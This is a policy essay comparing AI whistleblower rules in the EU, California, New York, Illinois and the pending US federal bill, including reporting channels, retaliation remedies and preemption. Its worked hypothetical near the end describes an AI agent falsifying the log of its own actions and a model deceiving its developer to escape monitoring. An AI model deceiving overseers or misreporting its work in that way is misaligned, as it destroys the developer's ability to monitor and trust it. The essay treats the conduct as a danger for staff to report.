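The EU extended its existing Whistleblower Directive to AI instead of writing a separate law. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, passed in 2024, the Directive applies to reports of breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026. The Directive already required reporting channels, banned retaliation and stopped employers from using contracts to waive its protections, so Article 87 gave AI staff all three instruments at once.

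The Directive protects reports about breaches of law, so a tester might again struggle to report a danger that is legal. But the AI Act makes more of the relevant conduct illegal. Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. A tester who thinks an evaluation was too weak to reveal a dangerous capability could often report that as a suspected breach of the Act, without having to find a promise the company had broken.

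A bigger limitation is that the Directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, while most frontier AI staff work in the United States or Britain. An engineer in San Francisco may be able to send European officials evidence about a model sold in Europe, but if their employer then fires them, they will probably have to sue in an American court under American law.

Those officials work for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions through it. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) calls it the world's first AI-specialised whistleblowing channel, though two of the paper's four authors advised the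 AI Office on it. Because the AI Office has technical staff, it should be better than an ordinary labour inspectorate at judging a complaint about an evaluation.

The tool, which takes external reports, opened more than eight months before Article 87 took effect. Until then, someone who reported a breach of the AI Act was protected only if the same conduct also fell under rules the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. If the AI Office published monthly figures for reports before and after August 2026, they would help show whether staff wait for legal protection before they report.

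The EU's Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, does not appear to have changed Article 87, but it postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Until those duties apply, staff can't report a company for breaching them. The delay matters much less at frontier developers, whose duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

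### What the EU's code asks of companies

The EU also has a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies choose whether to sign it, and those that do get an accepted way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and gives examples of what that might look like:

- anonymous surveys find that staff know about the reporting channels and are comfortable raising concerns
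- staff use the channels, and the company acts on their reports
- the company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find, for instance by publishing it
- the company does not retaliate against people who give authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

This describes a working channel better than most statutes do, because it covers whether staff trust and use the channel. But these are examples, and a signatory doesn't have to meet all of them. An earlier draft made non-retaliation a separate commitment.

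There is little sign so far that the Code has changed what companies publish. Mistral signed it and xAI signed its safety chapter, but the Future of Life Institute found in June 2026 that neither had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta, which refused to sign, scored far higher than both. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Code because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Even now, a company could probably defend a weak reporting channel by pointing to other evidence of a healthy risk culture.

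The Code is closest to the company-first view, except that a regulator has told companies what good practice is and can ask signatories how they follow it.

### What the bill in Congress would do

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is the leading U.S. federal proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with three Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the House version.

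The Senate bill would not require companies to create reporting channels, though accounts of it differ on this point. Apart from its title and definitions, it consists of a ban on retaliation, a procedure for bringing claims, a list of remedies and a rule against waivers. It is a clear example of putting legal protections first. The National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill, expects it to counter the chilling effect on internal reporting, but companies would still decide what internal channels, if any, to provide.

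Current and former employees and independent contractors could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency or Congress. They could also report to a supervisor or to a colleague they reasonably believe has authority to deal with the problem. Someone who reports only inside the company would get the same remedies as someone who goes to the government, unlike under Dodd-Frank, whose anti-retaliation protection the Supreme Court held does not cover people who report only internally.

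The bill covers information about security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, violations of federal law connected with AI, and a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage.

The words about an appropriate response could still cause trouble. Gitau and colleagues say that the wording is unprecedented in federal whistleblower law, that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that an employer could cite any cosmetic measure in its defence. They probably overstate the burden, because the bill also protects people who reasonably believe that they are reporting a violation, even if they are wrong. Timing is a worse problem, because when a tester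 first tells a manager about a danger, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so there may be no failure to report. Read literally, the bill could leave the earliest internal warning unprotected, the one most likely to prevent harm. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would solve both problems.

### Claims, deadlines and money

A worker would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. The procedure comes from AIR21, the aviation law of 2000, and divides the burden of proof much as SB 53 does.

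The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill gives workers six years to bring a claim. That is the bill's main time limit for going to court, but workers must first complain to the Labor Department. Under AIR21's procedure, they must do so within 90 days of the retaliation, and the bill sets no other deadline for that complaint. A fired tester who relied on the six-year figure and waited until the fourth month would therefore probably have no case, though Congress could fix this with one sentence in the bill.

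Workers who win would get their jobs back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. The bill doesn't specify whether lost pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. They argue that a remedy covering 20% to 30% of the real loss would be inadequate.

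Even if courts ignored equity, the bill would compensate some staff fairly well. It would do worst for long-serving staff whose early grants had grown the most. Suppose half of an engineer's $557,000 annual package is salary and the engineer is out of work for two years. The bill would double the $557,000 in lost salary to $1,114,000, which equals the engineer's entire lost pay if the shares are worth what they were when the company granted them. If the shares have tripled in value, the total loss is about $2.2 million and doubled salary covers half of it. Doubled salary would cover only 25% of the loss if the shares were worth about seven times their original value, which is possible at the most successful AI companies. Gitau and colleagues propose naming equity explicitly in the bill.

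No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not require workers to go through arbitration before seeking relief. This would keep disputes out of private proceedings, where colleagues and regulators might never hear of them. The bill doesn't mention non-disclosure agreements, but its supporters read the ban on waivers as preventing a company from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against someone who has made a protected report. The bill would not punish a company for asking staff to sign a misleading agreement, even though signing one can be enough to deter them from reporting.

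### How supporters want to change it

Gitau and colleagues published their proposed amendments in July 2026, on behalf of AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank. They want the bill to pass even without the amendments. None of the amendments would require companies to run a reporting channel, so even the bill's most demanding supporters have not asked Congress to combine a mandate with legal protections in this law.

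They would make it illegal to impede a report, including by imposing a confidentiality agreement that staff could reasonably read as forbidding one. They modelled this on the SEC rule used against KBR. It is probably the most valuable of the amendments, since it could help staff who have not yet decided whether to speak. But the proposed wording doesn't give any agency the job of looking for offending contracts, as the SEC's enforcement division does.

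They would also protect outside evaluators. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it would not stop a developer from cutting off an evaluation firm whose employee had reported a problem. Narrow coverage has caused problems in finance. According to Gitau and colleagues, more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley were dismissed because the Labor Department read the Act narrowly, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress had to amend the Act in 2010 to address this. Sayidali and colleagues add that developers can use their terms of service to revoke the access of unpaid academics and invited red-teamers.

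Many staff at AI companies have visas that depend on their employer. Someone on an H-1B visa who loses their job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country, which is much less time than a retaliation case takes. Under the proposed amendment, a person who credibly showed that retaliation had put their immigration status at risk would get work authorisation for up to two years, renewable while their complaint continued. This would remove a severe threat, but it would bring immigration into a bill that has so far had support from both parties.

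The proposed penalties are the most open to objection. The bill contains no fines, and the amendments would allow up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, which is 5,000 times California's maximum of $10,000. A fine of that size would certainly get executives' attention, but it might also make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever raised a concern, even with good reason.

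Managers who deliberately retaliated could also go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years in aggravated cases. But Gitau and colleagues define an aggravated case to include any retaliation against someone who disclosed a substantial and specific danger. The bill exists mainly to protect reports of such dangers, so the five-year maximum would apply to most safety cases.

Another amendment would treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise, as California law already does. This would help employees, who often struggle to prove an employer's motive. But a manager could wait until the 90 days had passed, and an employee who expected to lose their job could file a report to gain the protection.

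Gitau and colleagues also want courts to be able to keep whistleblowers in their jobs during a case. AIR21's procedure already lets the Labor Department order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause to believe there was retaliation, so Gitau and colleagues are not quite right to treat the bill as offering relief only after a worker has won. Courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce these early orders under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same procedure, so a clear rule would still be useful.

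The last amendment would protect people who go public if official reports have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. It would exclude classified information but otherwise do little to limit what they may reveal. A tester who published the exact method for getting past a model's safeguards could make an imminent danger worse, so the amendment probably needs to limit technical detail to what the warning requires.

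### Why the bill has not passed

The bill has had organised support from early on. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which is responsible for the bill. More than a year after the bill's introduction, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced".

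Grassley then tried two shortcuts. In June 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, he and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September he tried to pass the standalone bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending. No public explanation establishes whether the delay reflects opposition or ordinary congressional slowness. It is also unclear whether the bill is one of the whistleblower measures that AI companies have reportedly lobbied against.

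*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defence bill was still unfinished on 1 December and that the public argument over its technology provisions was about chip exports to China. If neither version passes before the current Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats will control both chambers after the November elections. Democratic control need not hurt a bill with sponsors from both parties, but the bill will have to compete with a long list of planned investigations.

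### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. SB 53 also has whistleblower provisions, but the RAISE Act has none. Early versions of the bill would have banned retaliation against staff who reported serious risks, but legislators removed the ban before passing it in June 2025.

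They lost less than it seems because New York already had one of the country's stronger general whistleblower laws. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report a violation of law, or an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A tester in New York can therefore report a dangerous but lawful release without being a "covered employee" or showing a catastrophic risk. Once the RAISE Act is in force, skipping an evaluation that the company promised in its framework will also violate the law. But Section 740 probably doesn't protect staff who live and work in California, even if their company sells its models in New York.

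Under Section 740, employees are also generally expected to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before they go to the government. Exceptions apply if, for instance, the danger is imminent and serious or the employee reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. New York therefore directs employees to their employer first but doesn't require the employer to have a safe channel for the report, so a mandate to provide one would fit this law better than it would fit most others.

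Illinois is in a similar position. Protection came first there, because the state broadened its general whistleblower law from January 2025, before it adopted SB 315, a frontier AI safety law. The general law covers reports to supervisors, officers and board members as well as to the government, and it requires only a good-faith belief.

Other states have considered the combined approach. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), as introduced in January, would have required public safety plans and protected whistleblowers in the same act.

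### What federal preemption would remove

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding funds from states that had them, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the larger threat to SB 53 is preemption by Congress, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

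In June 2026 Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of frontier models but let them keep laws of "general applicability". Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that this preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The sponsors later split the draft into 11 bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to publish a safety framework and undergo independent audits. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

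The effect on a tester would depend on which part of state law Congress displaced. General whistleblower laws would very likely survive, since they apply to every employer. But California's general law protects a tester who reports a skipped evaluation only because SB 53 made it illegal to break a published framework. If Congress removed that duty without replacing it, the tester would lose that protection, as in 2025. If the FRONTIER Act replaced it with a federal duty to follow the framework, California's general law would still protect the tester, who could report a violation of federal law instead.

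SB 53's retaliation ban and channel mandate are more exposed to preemption because they apply only to frontier developers. According to an unsigned summary on PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which would seem to leave employment rules alone. The word "federalized" suggests broader preemption. Steptoe's summary of the bill mentions no federal channel mandate or retaliation ban to replace California's. The state could therefore lose the only US requirement written for AI reporting channels while Congress debates a whistleblower bill that has no such requirement.

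Sayidali and colleagues note that the June draft contained some whistleblower protections, which would have combined protection with preemption in one bill. Transparency International U.S. (2025) had joined a coalition that opposed such bargains, writing that whistleblower protections "must never be traded for preemption". By late November, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Under that version, SB 53's channel mandate would have a good chance of surviving.

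### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The main commitments that the Associated Press reported were internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these requires a company to run a reporting channel for staff or bars it from punishing people who report.

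The commitments could still help a tester, who could take a concern to an outside auditor that had no part in the release decision, or to a board committee if executives had dismissed it. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and a company could meet all three commitments without telling its staff how to contact the auditor or the committee.

The table compares these measures with SB 53, as they stood in December 2026.

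| Measure | Channel mandate | Anti-retaliation protection | Contracts that silence staff | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Yes, from 50 workers | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Cannot waive the protections | Both together |
| EU Code of Practice | No; active use of channels is an example of good practice | No; non-retaliation is an example of good practice | No specific rule | Company practice, guided by a regulator |
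| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large frontier developers | Yes, for covered employees | Cannot prevent protected reports | Both together |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | No | Yes, including independent contractors | Cannot waive rights or force arbitration first | Protection first |
| New York's RAISE Act and Labor Law | No | Yes, under the general law | No rule in the RAISE Act | Protection first |
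| Illinois's general whistleblower law | No | Yes | Company policies cannot block reports to the government | Protection first |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No | None reported | None reported | Company practice first |

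## Can law and company practice develop together?

Law and company practice can develop together if the law covers the matters where staff can't safely rely on their employer and companies experiment with the rest. The law would protect people who report, require large developers to run a reporting channel, and void contracts that silence staff. Each company would decide how its channel works and publish the results. On fixed dates, an agency would use those results to revise the rules.

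The EU and California already combine legal protections with internal reporting channels. But neither collects comparable figures from companies on how the channels perform, so neither has much evidence to guide changes to its rules.

### Rules that companies write and the state checks

The idea behind the design appeared in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982), which proposed that government compel each company to write rules suited to its own business. An agency would approve the rules or send them back, and breaking approved rules would be an offence. The company would pay for its own inspectors, and government would mainly check that those inspectors were independent and tough enough.

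Braithwaite thought company inspectors could find more problems than government inspectors. An American drug company executive told him that staff had instructions to answer only the questions government inspectors asked, while the company's own inspectors could ask anyone anything. But a company that can find problems may still be unwilling to fix them. Braithwaite therefore wanted a company's compliance director to tell the agency whenever management overruled the compliance staff, and to be criminally liable for not doing so.

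According to *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), a later study of food safety, chemical accidents and pollution, this approach suits problems where government can't easily measure the result it wants, and where companies differ or change too much for one detailed rule. AI reporting channels fit this description fairly well. The most important results are disasters avoided because someone spoke up, and nobody can count those. There are only a few frontier developers, but their models and tests change quickly.

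The approach also needs a capable regulator. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, call government a "meta-regulator" because it directs companies to regulate themselves and keeps the power to judge how well they do it. An agency without technical staff could check whether a reporting channel exists but not whether an investigator understood a complaint about a model.

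Evidence from environmental regulation is encouraging but limited. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but doesn't require them to carry out the plans. In one survey cited in *Management-Based Regulation*, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. But a facility counted even if it carried out only a few, and the projects often saved money, which delaying a model release usually doesn't. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection. Likewise, a reporting channel can't replace rules on what companies may release.

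SB 53 contains part of Braithwaite's model. Large developers write their own safety frameworks and face penalties for breaking them, but no agency approves the frameworks first. Approval would be practical with so few companies. Canada approves fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the less well-funded US regulator checks them afterwards. But approval can be slow. Braithwaite cites 1973 figures showing that US nuclear construction permits took six months on average when only the applicant took part and 29 months when an outside party had full rights to intervene. An AI company could avoid the wait by running its reporting channel while the agency reviewed it.

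A developer's framework could also make the details of its reporting channel enforceable. The California Legislature's text requires each framework to describe the internal governance practices that will ensure the company carries it out. If a developer described its reporting procedure there, failing to follow it would breach the framework and could bring a penalty. Few companies would volunteer to do this, but a short amendment could require it.

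### What needs law now, and what can wait?

An element of internal reporting needs to be set by law now if the company benefits from getting it wrong and an employee would be harmed by the mistake. Companies can experiment with an element if several approaches are plausible and an agency can correct a bad one before it does much harm. Schuett and colleagues similarly say that the right level of detail differs between requirements, and that regulators can judge a company's practice more easily than they can write a detailed rule for it.

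| Element | Where to settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remedies for retaliation | Law | A company can't be a fair judge of a claim against itself |
| Waivers and silencing contracts | Law | Companies benefit from clauses that staff wrongly believe are valid |
| Protection for external reports | Law | Staff need somewhere to go if the company won't act |
| A confidential, anonymous channel | Law, in general terms | The companies least willing to hear concerns are the least likely to build one |
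| Yearly figures on reports | Law | Companies fear looking worse than competitors that publish nothing |
| Who investigates | Trial, but never the person who made the disputed decision | Nobody knows whether lawyers, compliance staff or engineers handle AI concerns best |
| Technical review | Trial | Tests change quickly and few people can judge them |
| Response times | Trial, within an outer limit | The right deadline depends on the danger and the release date |
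| Appeals | Trial, but every company must offer one | A board committee and an outside expert have different weaknesses |

The law should leave some details, such as response times, until companies have tried different approaches. The EU gives companies three months to report back, which is reasonable for a bribery allegation but too long for a tester whose model goes on sale in ten days. One company could promise an answer before releasing any model that the report concerns, while another could set a two-week deadline. After a year or two, an agency could compare how often staff at each company received an answer soon enough to be useful.

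An appeal could go to a board committee, which can overrule executives but may understand little of the technical dispute, or to an outside expert, who may understand the dispute but have no power inside the company. The law could require some form of appeal and let companies choose between the two, provided they reported how often an appeal changed the result. With only a few cases a year, the agency would need to read the case files as well as the reported figures.

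Technical review is harder to try out safely, because if a reviewer misses a real danger, it may be too late to correct the mistake. From the start, companies should probably have to get a second opinion on the most serious reports, even if they choose who gives it.

The law can also require a result and let companies decide how to reach it. The US Department of Agriculture does this for meat. It requires processors to write their own safety plans, and it also sets limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. For reporting channels, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* suggests testing a random sample of employees, 90% of whom would have to correctly answer at least 80% of non-trivial questions about their reporting options. Companies could train staff however they liked, but a company with a hotline that few employees knew about would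 fail the test.

### What California will learn, and what it won't

SB 53 creates two yearly reviews that could start a learning cycle. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report that anonymises and combines what covered employees have reported. By the same date and every year afterwards, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change certain definitions. Both reports go to the legislature.

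The Attorney General's report will cover only reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed since the previous edition. It will leave out concerns that staff raised only inside their company or with a federal authority, and the law does not require it to include violations reported by other employees or by contractors. If it shows three reports in a year, legislators won't know whether companies resolved fifty other concerns internally or received none.

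SB 53 also doesn't require the report to cover what companies did about the concerns or what happened to the people who raised them. The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or a company's trade secrets. This is sensible, but with so few reports it may remove most of the useful detail. The Attorney General may pass individual employee reports to the legislature after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security, and the legislature could learn more from these.

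The Department of Technology's review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It doesn't have to consider who counts as a covered employee, how large a catastrophic risk must be, or what makes a channel "reasonable", although a tester's protection and access to a working channel depend on these terms. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers, so its review might at least settle the current uncertainty about which companies those are.

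The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but according to the California Legislature's analysis, late amendments replaced this power with the yearly recommendations. Elected legislators should arguably decide whom a law covers, but they could still let an agency adjust response times or reporting forms within set limits, and require it to publish its reasons if it leaves them unchanged.

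Most of the missing figures would be easy to collect. Large developers already have to share internal reports and their responses with officers and directors every quarter. SB 53 could require them to send the Attorney General yearly figures from the same records on how many reports they received, how long they took to answer, how each case ended and how many reporters later complained of retaliation. The Attorney General could publish totals for the industry, which would make it harder for colleagues to identify anyone.

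An outside reviewer could check the files behind the figures. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) recommend yearly reviews as part of their more ambitious options and cite evidence that employees may tell reviewers about problems they haven't shared with senior managers. But a compliance review covers only whether a company followed its framework, so a reviewer could confirm that the company handled a report correctly without assessing whether it was right to release the model.

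### One report under four sets of rules

Suppose a tester discovers that an AI agent used inside a company has been falsifying the log of its actions. Fixing the problem would delay a launch by six weeks. The tester reports it, but the head of research, who runs the launch, decides that the other safeguards are good enough and closes the matter as a business decision. A month later, the tester's manager takes the tester off the project. The head of research may be right about the safeguards, and each set of rules below has to allow for that.

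**Company policy only.** A good policy might let the tester get a second opinion from an engineer outside the launch team. But the company decides whether the policy entitles the tester to one, and whether removing the tester was retaliation. If the tester goes to a regulator, the company may try to enforce a confidentiality agreement. People outside the company will probably never hear of the problem.

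**With legal protection only**, the tester can challenge the removal in court and take the concern to the government. But the company doesn't have to give the report to anyone independent, so the head of research may be the only person inside who considers it. The government may not be able to do much either. LawAI points out that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law.

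**Channel mandate only.** With a channel like the one SB 53 requires, the tester can report anonymously and receives monthly updates. Directors learn of the report within three months, which may be after the launch. The company can lawfully answer that it has reviewed the problem and will do nothing. If the manager guesses who wrote the report, the tester has no remedy, and colleagues who see what happened will be less likely to use the channel.

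With all of these measures combined, the head of research can't close a report about their own decision, so someone else has to examine the log. If that person recommends a delay and executives refuse, a rule like Braithwaite's would require the compliance director to tell the agency. The tester can also go to the agency directly and ask a court to reverse the removal. The company has to include the case in its yearly figures as a safety concern closed for business reasons. If the agency finds that companies often close serious concerns for business reasons, it can require a second technical opinion at its next review.

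Even then, the company can launch the model. The combined design makes it more likely that a competent person will examine the danger and that the government will know about it, but neither the tester nor the agency can veto the launch. A legislature that wants someone to have that power has to grant it separately.

Under California's rules, whether the company must report this case depends partly on where the agent falsified the log. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts as a critical safety incident only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the agent did this during ordinary work and met that risk standard, the company would have to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, even if it considered the matter a business decision.

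If the agent did it in a test designed to provoke deception, the company would have no incident to report. The tester would then have to show a catastrophic danger or a breach of the safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers' frameworks to describe how they manage the risk of models evading oversight during internal use, so the tester might find a relevant commitment there if the company had made a clear one.

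### Would companies promise less?

If the law protects staff who report a broken company promise, a company can reduce its exposure by making fewer promises. In March 2025, a draft of California's expert report on frontier AI seemed to suggest protecting reports of dangerous but lawful conduct only when it violated company policy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that this would discourage companies from adopting strong safety policies and might lead to riskier conduct overall.

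*Management-Based Regulation* reaches a similar result with a simple model. A company first decides whether to make a plan, which costs C. It then learns M, the net gain or loss from carrying the plan out. If nobody can force it to continue, it carries out the plan only when M is a gain, so it makes a plan whenever the expected gain from those cases exceeds C. If the state doesn't require companies to make plans but forces them to carry out any they do make, the expected gain falls and some companies stop planning.

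Suppose a company is considering a promise to run an extra evaluation before each release. Writing the procedure costs $1 million. Keeping the promise has a 70% chance of bringing a net gain of $4 million, perhaps by winning cautious customers, and a 30% chance of delaying a release and causing a net loss of $10 million. These figures are hypothetical.

If the company can drop the promise when it becomes expensive, it expects to gain 70% of $4 million, or $2.8 million, less the $1 million cost of writing the procedure. That leaves $1.8 million, so it makes the promise. If the law forces it to keep the promise, it must also subtract 30% of $10 million, or $3 million. It then expects to lose $1.2 million, so it doesn't make the promise.

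If the only sanction is a fine of $1 million, SB 53's maximum for one violation, the company would rather pay it than lose $10 million. Even if it is certain to be caught, it expects to gain $1.5 million, so it still makes the promise and breaks it when the evaluation would cause a delay. California's fines may therefore be too small either to deter large developers from making strong promises or to make them keep those promises. Bad publicity and lawsuits would add to the penalty for breaking one. Raising the fine without setting a minimum for what companies must promise would worsen the problem that Bullock and Arnold describe.

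The best solution for whistleblowers is to protect reports of danger whether or not the company has promised anything. Bullock and Arnold give several precedents, including a federal law that protects railway workers who report a hazardous condition in good faith. A company covered by such a rule can't take away a tester's protection by deleting a commitment. SB 53 gives this protection only to covered employees, so if a company removes a commitment from its framework, an engineer outside the safety team may lose protection for reporting the same conduct.

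Danger-based protection doesn't remove the incentive to write a vague framework, because the company still wants to avoid fines. *Management-Based Regulation* proposes requiring planning as well as implementation, with a regulator able to judge whether the plan is serious. Under SB 53, however, nobody can reject a framework for being vague.

Some evidence suggests that companies treat binding and voluntary promises differently. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. This separation is consistent with wanting to limit legal exposure, though the compliance framework is broader than the policy in some respects.

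Companies also weaken promises for reasons unrelated to whistleblowers. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause from its voluntary policy, which SB 53 doesn't enforce. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also says that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. A law that leads companies to delete promises they never meant to keep does little harm, and the public at least learns that the companies won't keep them.

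### Minimum standards, small developers and secrets

A legal minimum could become the most that companies do. OpenAI's policy is mixed evidence for this, since it accepts a wider range of safety concerns than California requires but promises stricter confidentiality only in Europe, where the law demands it. A fixed rule makes the problem worse because companies don't expect it to become stricter. Scheduled revision gives them a reason to prepare for a higher standard, and published results let staff compare employers. The statute should also specify that having the required channel doesn't by itself prove that a company treated an employee fairly. Otherwise courts could come to accept compliance as a defence, as they did with grievance procedures in discrimination cases.

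Some of these duties would be expensive for small developers. Homewood and colleagues note that part of the cost of an outside review is fixed regardless of its scope, so a review may be too expensive for a small company. Anthropic praised SB 53 for focusing on large companies. But training a model with more than 10^26 operations probably costs tens of millions of dollars, and even a relatively small company that can afford this can afford a hotline.

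Staff at smaller frontier developers have little beyond legal protection, because SB 53 doesn't require these companies to run an internal reporting channel or publish a safety framework. The legislature recognised in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future. The state could offer these companies a shared channel run by an outside body. The EU already allows companies with 50 to 249 workers to share resources for receiving and investigating reports. Braithwaite would have government inspect small firms directly, because they can't afford their own compliance staff.

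The worry about trade secrets is more serious, because a safety report may describe an unreleased model or a way around its safeguards. Outside reviewers create a similar risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend controls such as supervised reading rooms, limited access and a record of every file a reviewer opens. A government office that receives employee reports could use the same controls.

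SB 53 already exempts employee reports from public records requests, but LawAI notes that it sets no confidentiality or anonymity requirements for reports made to the state. Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government hotline or office for AI reports. They argue that this would help companies as well as whistleblowers, because it would make leaks to competitors less likely.

Companies that don't trust the government with their secrets may protect themselves by telling their own staff less. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the legal scholar Mark Lemley's suggestion that legal protection for software secrets reduces the need for physical barriers and may encourage companies to share more. If that is right, careless handling of one report could lead developers to restrict access to test results, leaving fewer people able to notice the next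 danger. A first report can usually avoid this problem by leaving out the company's secrets. The tester in the example could tell an official that the agent falsified its log and that the company decided to launch anyway, without handing over the model or the method it used.
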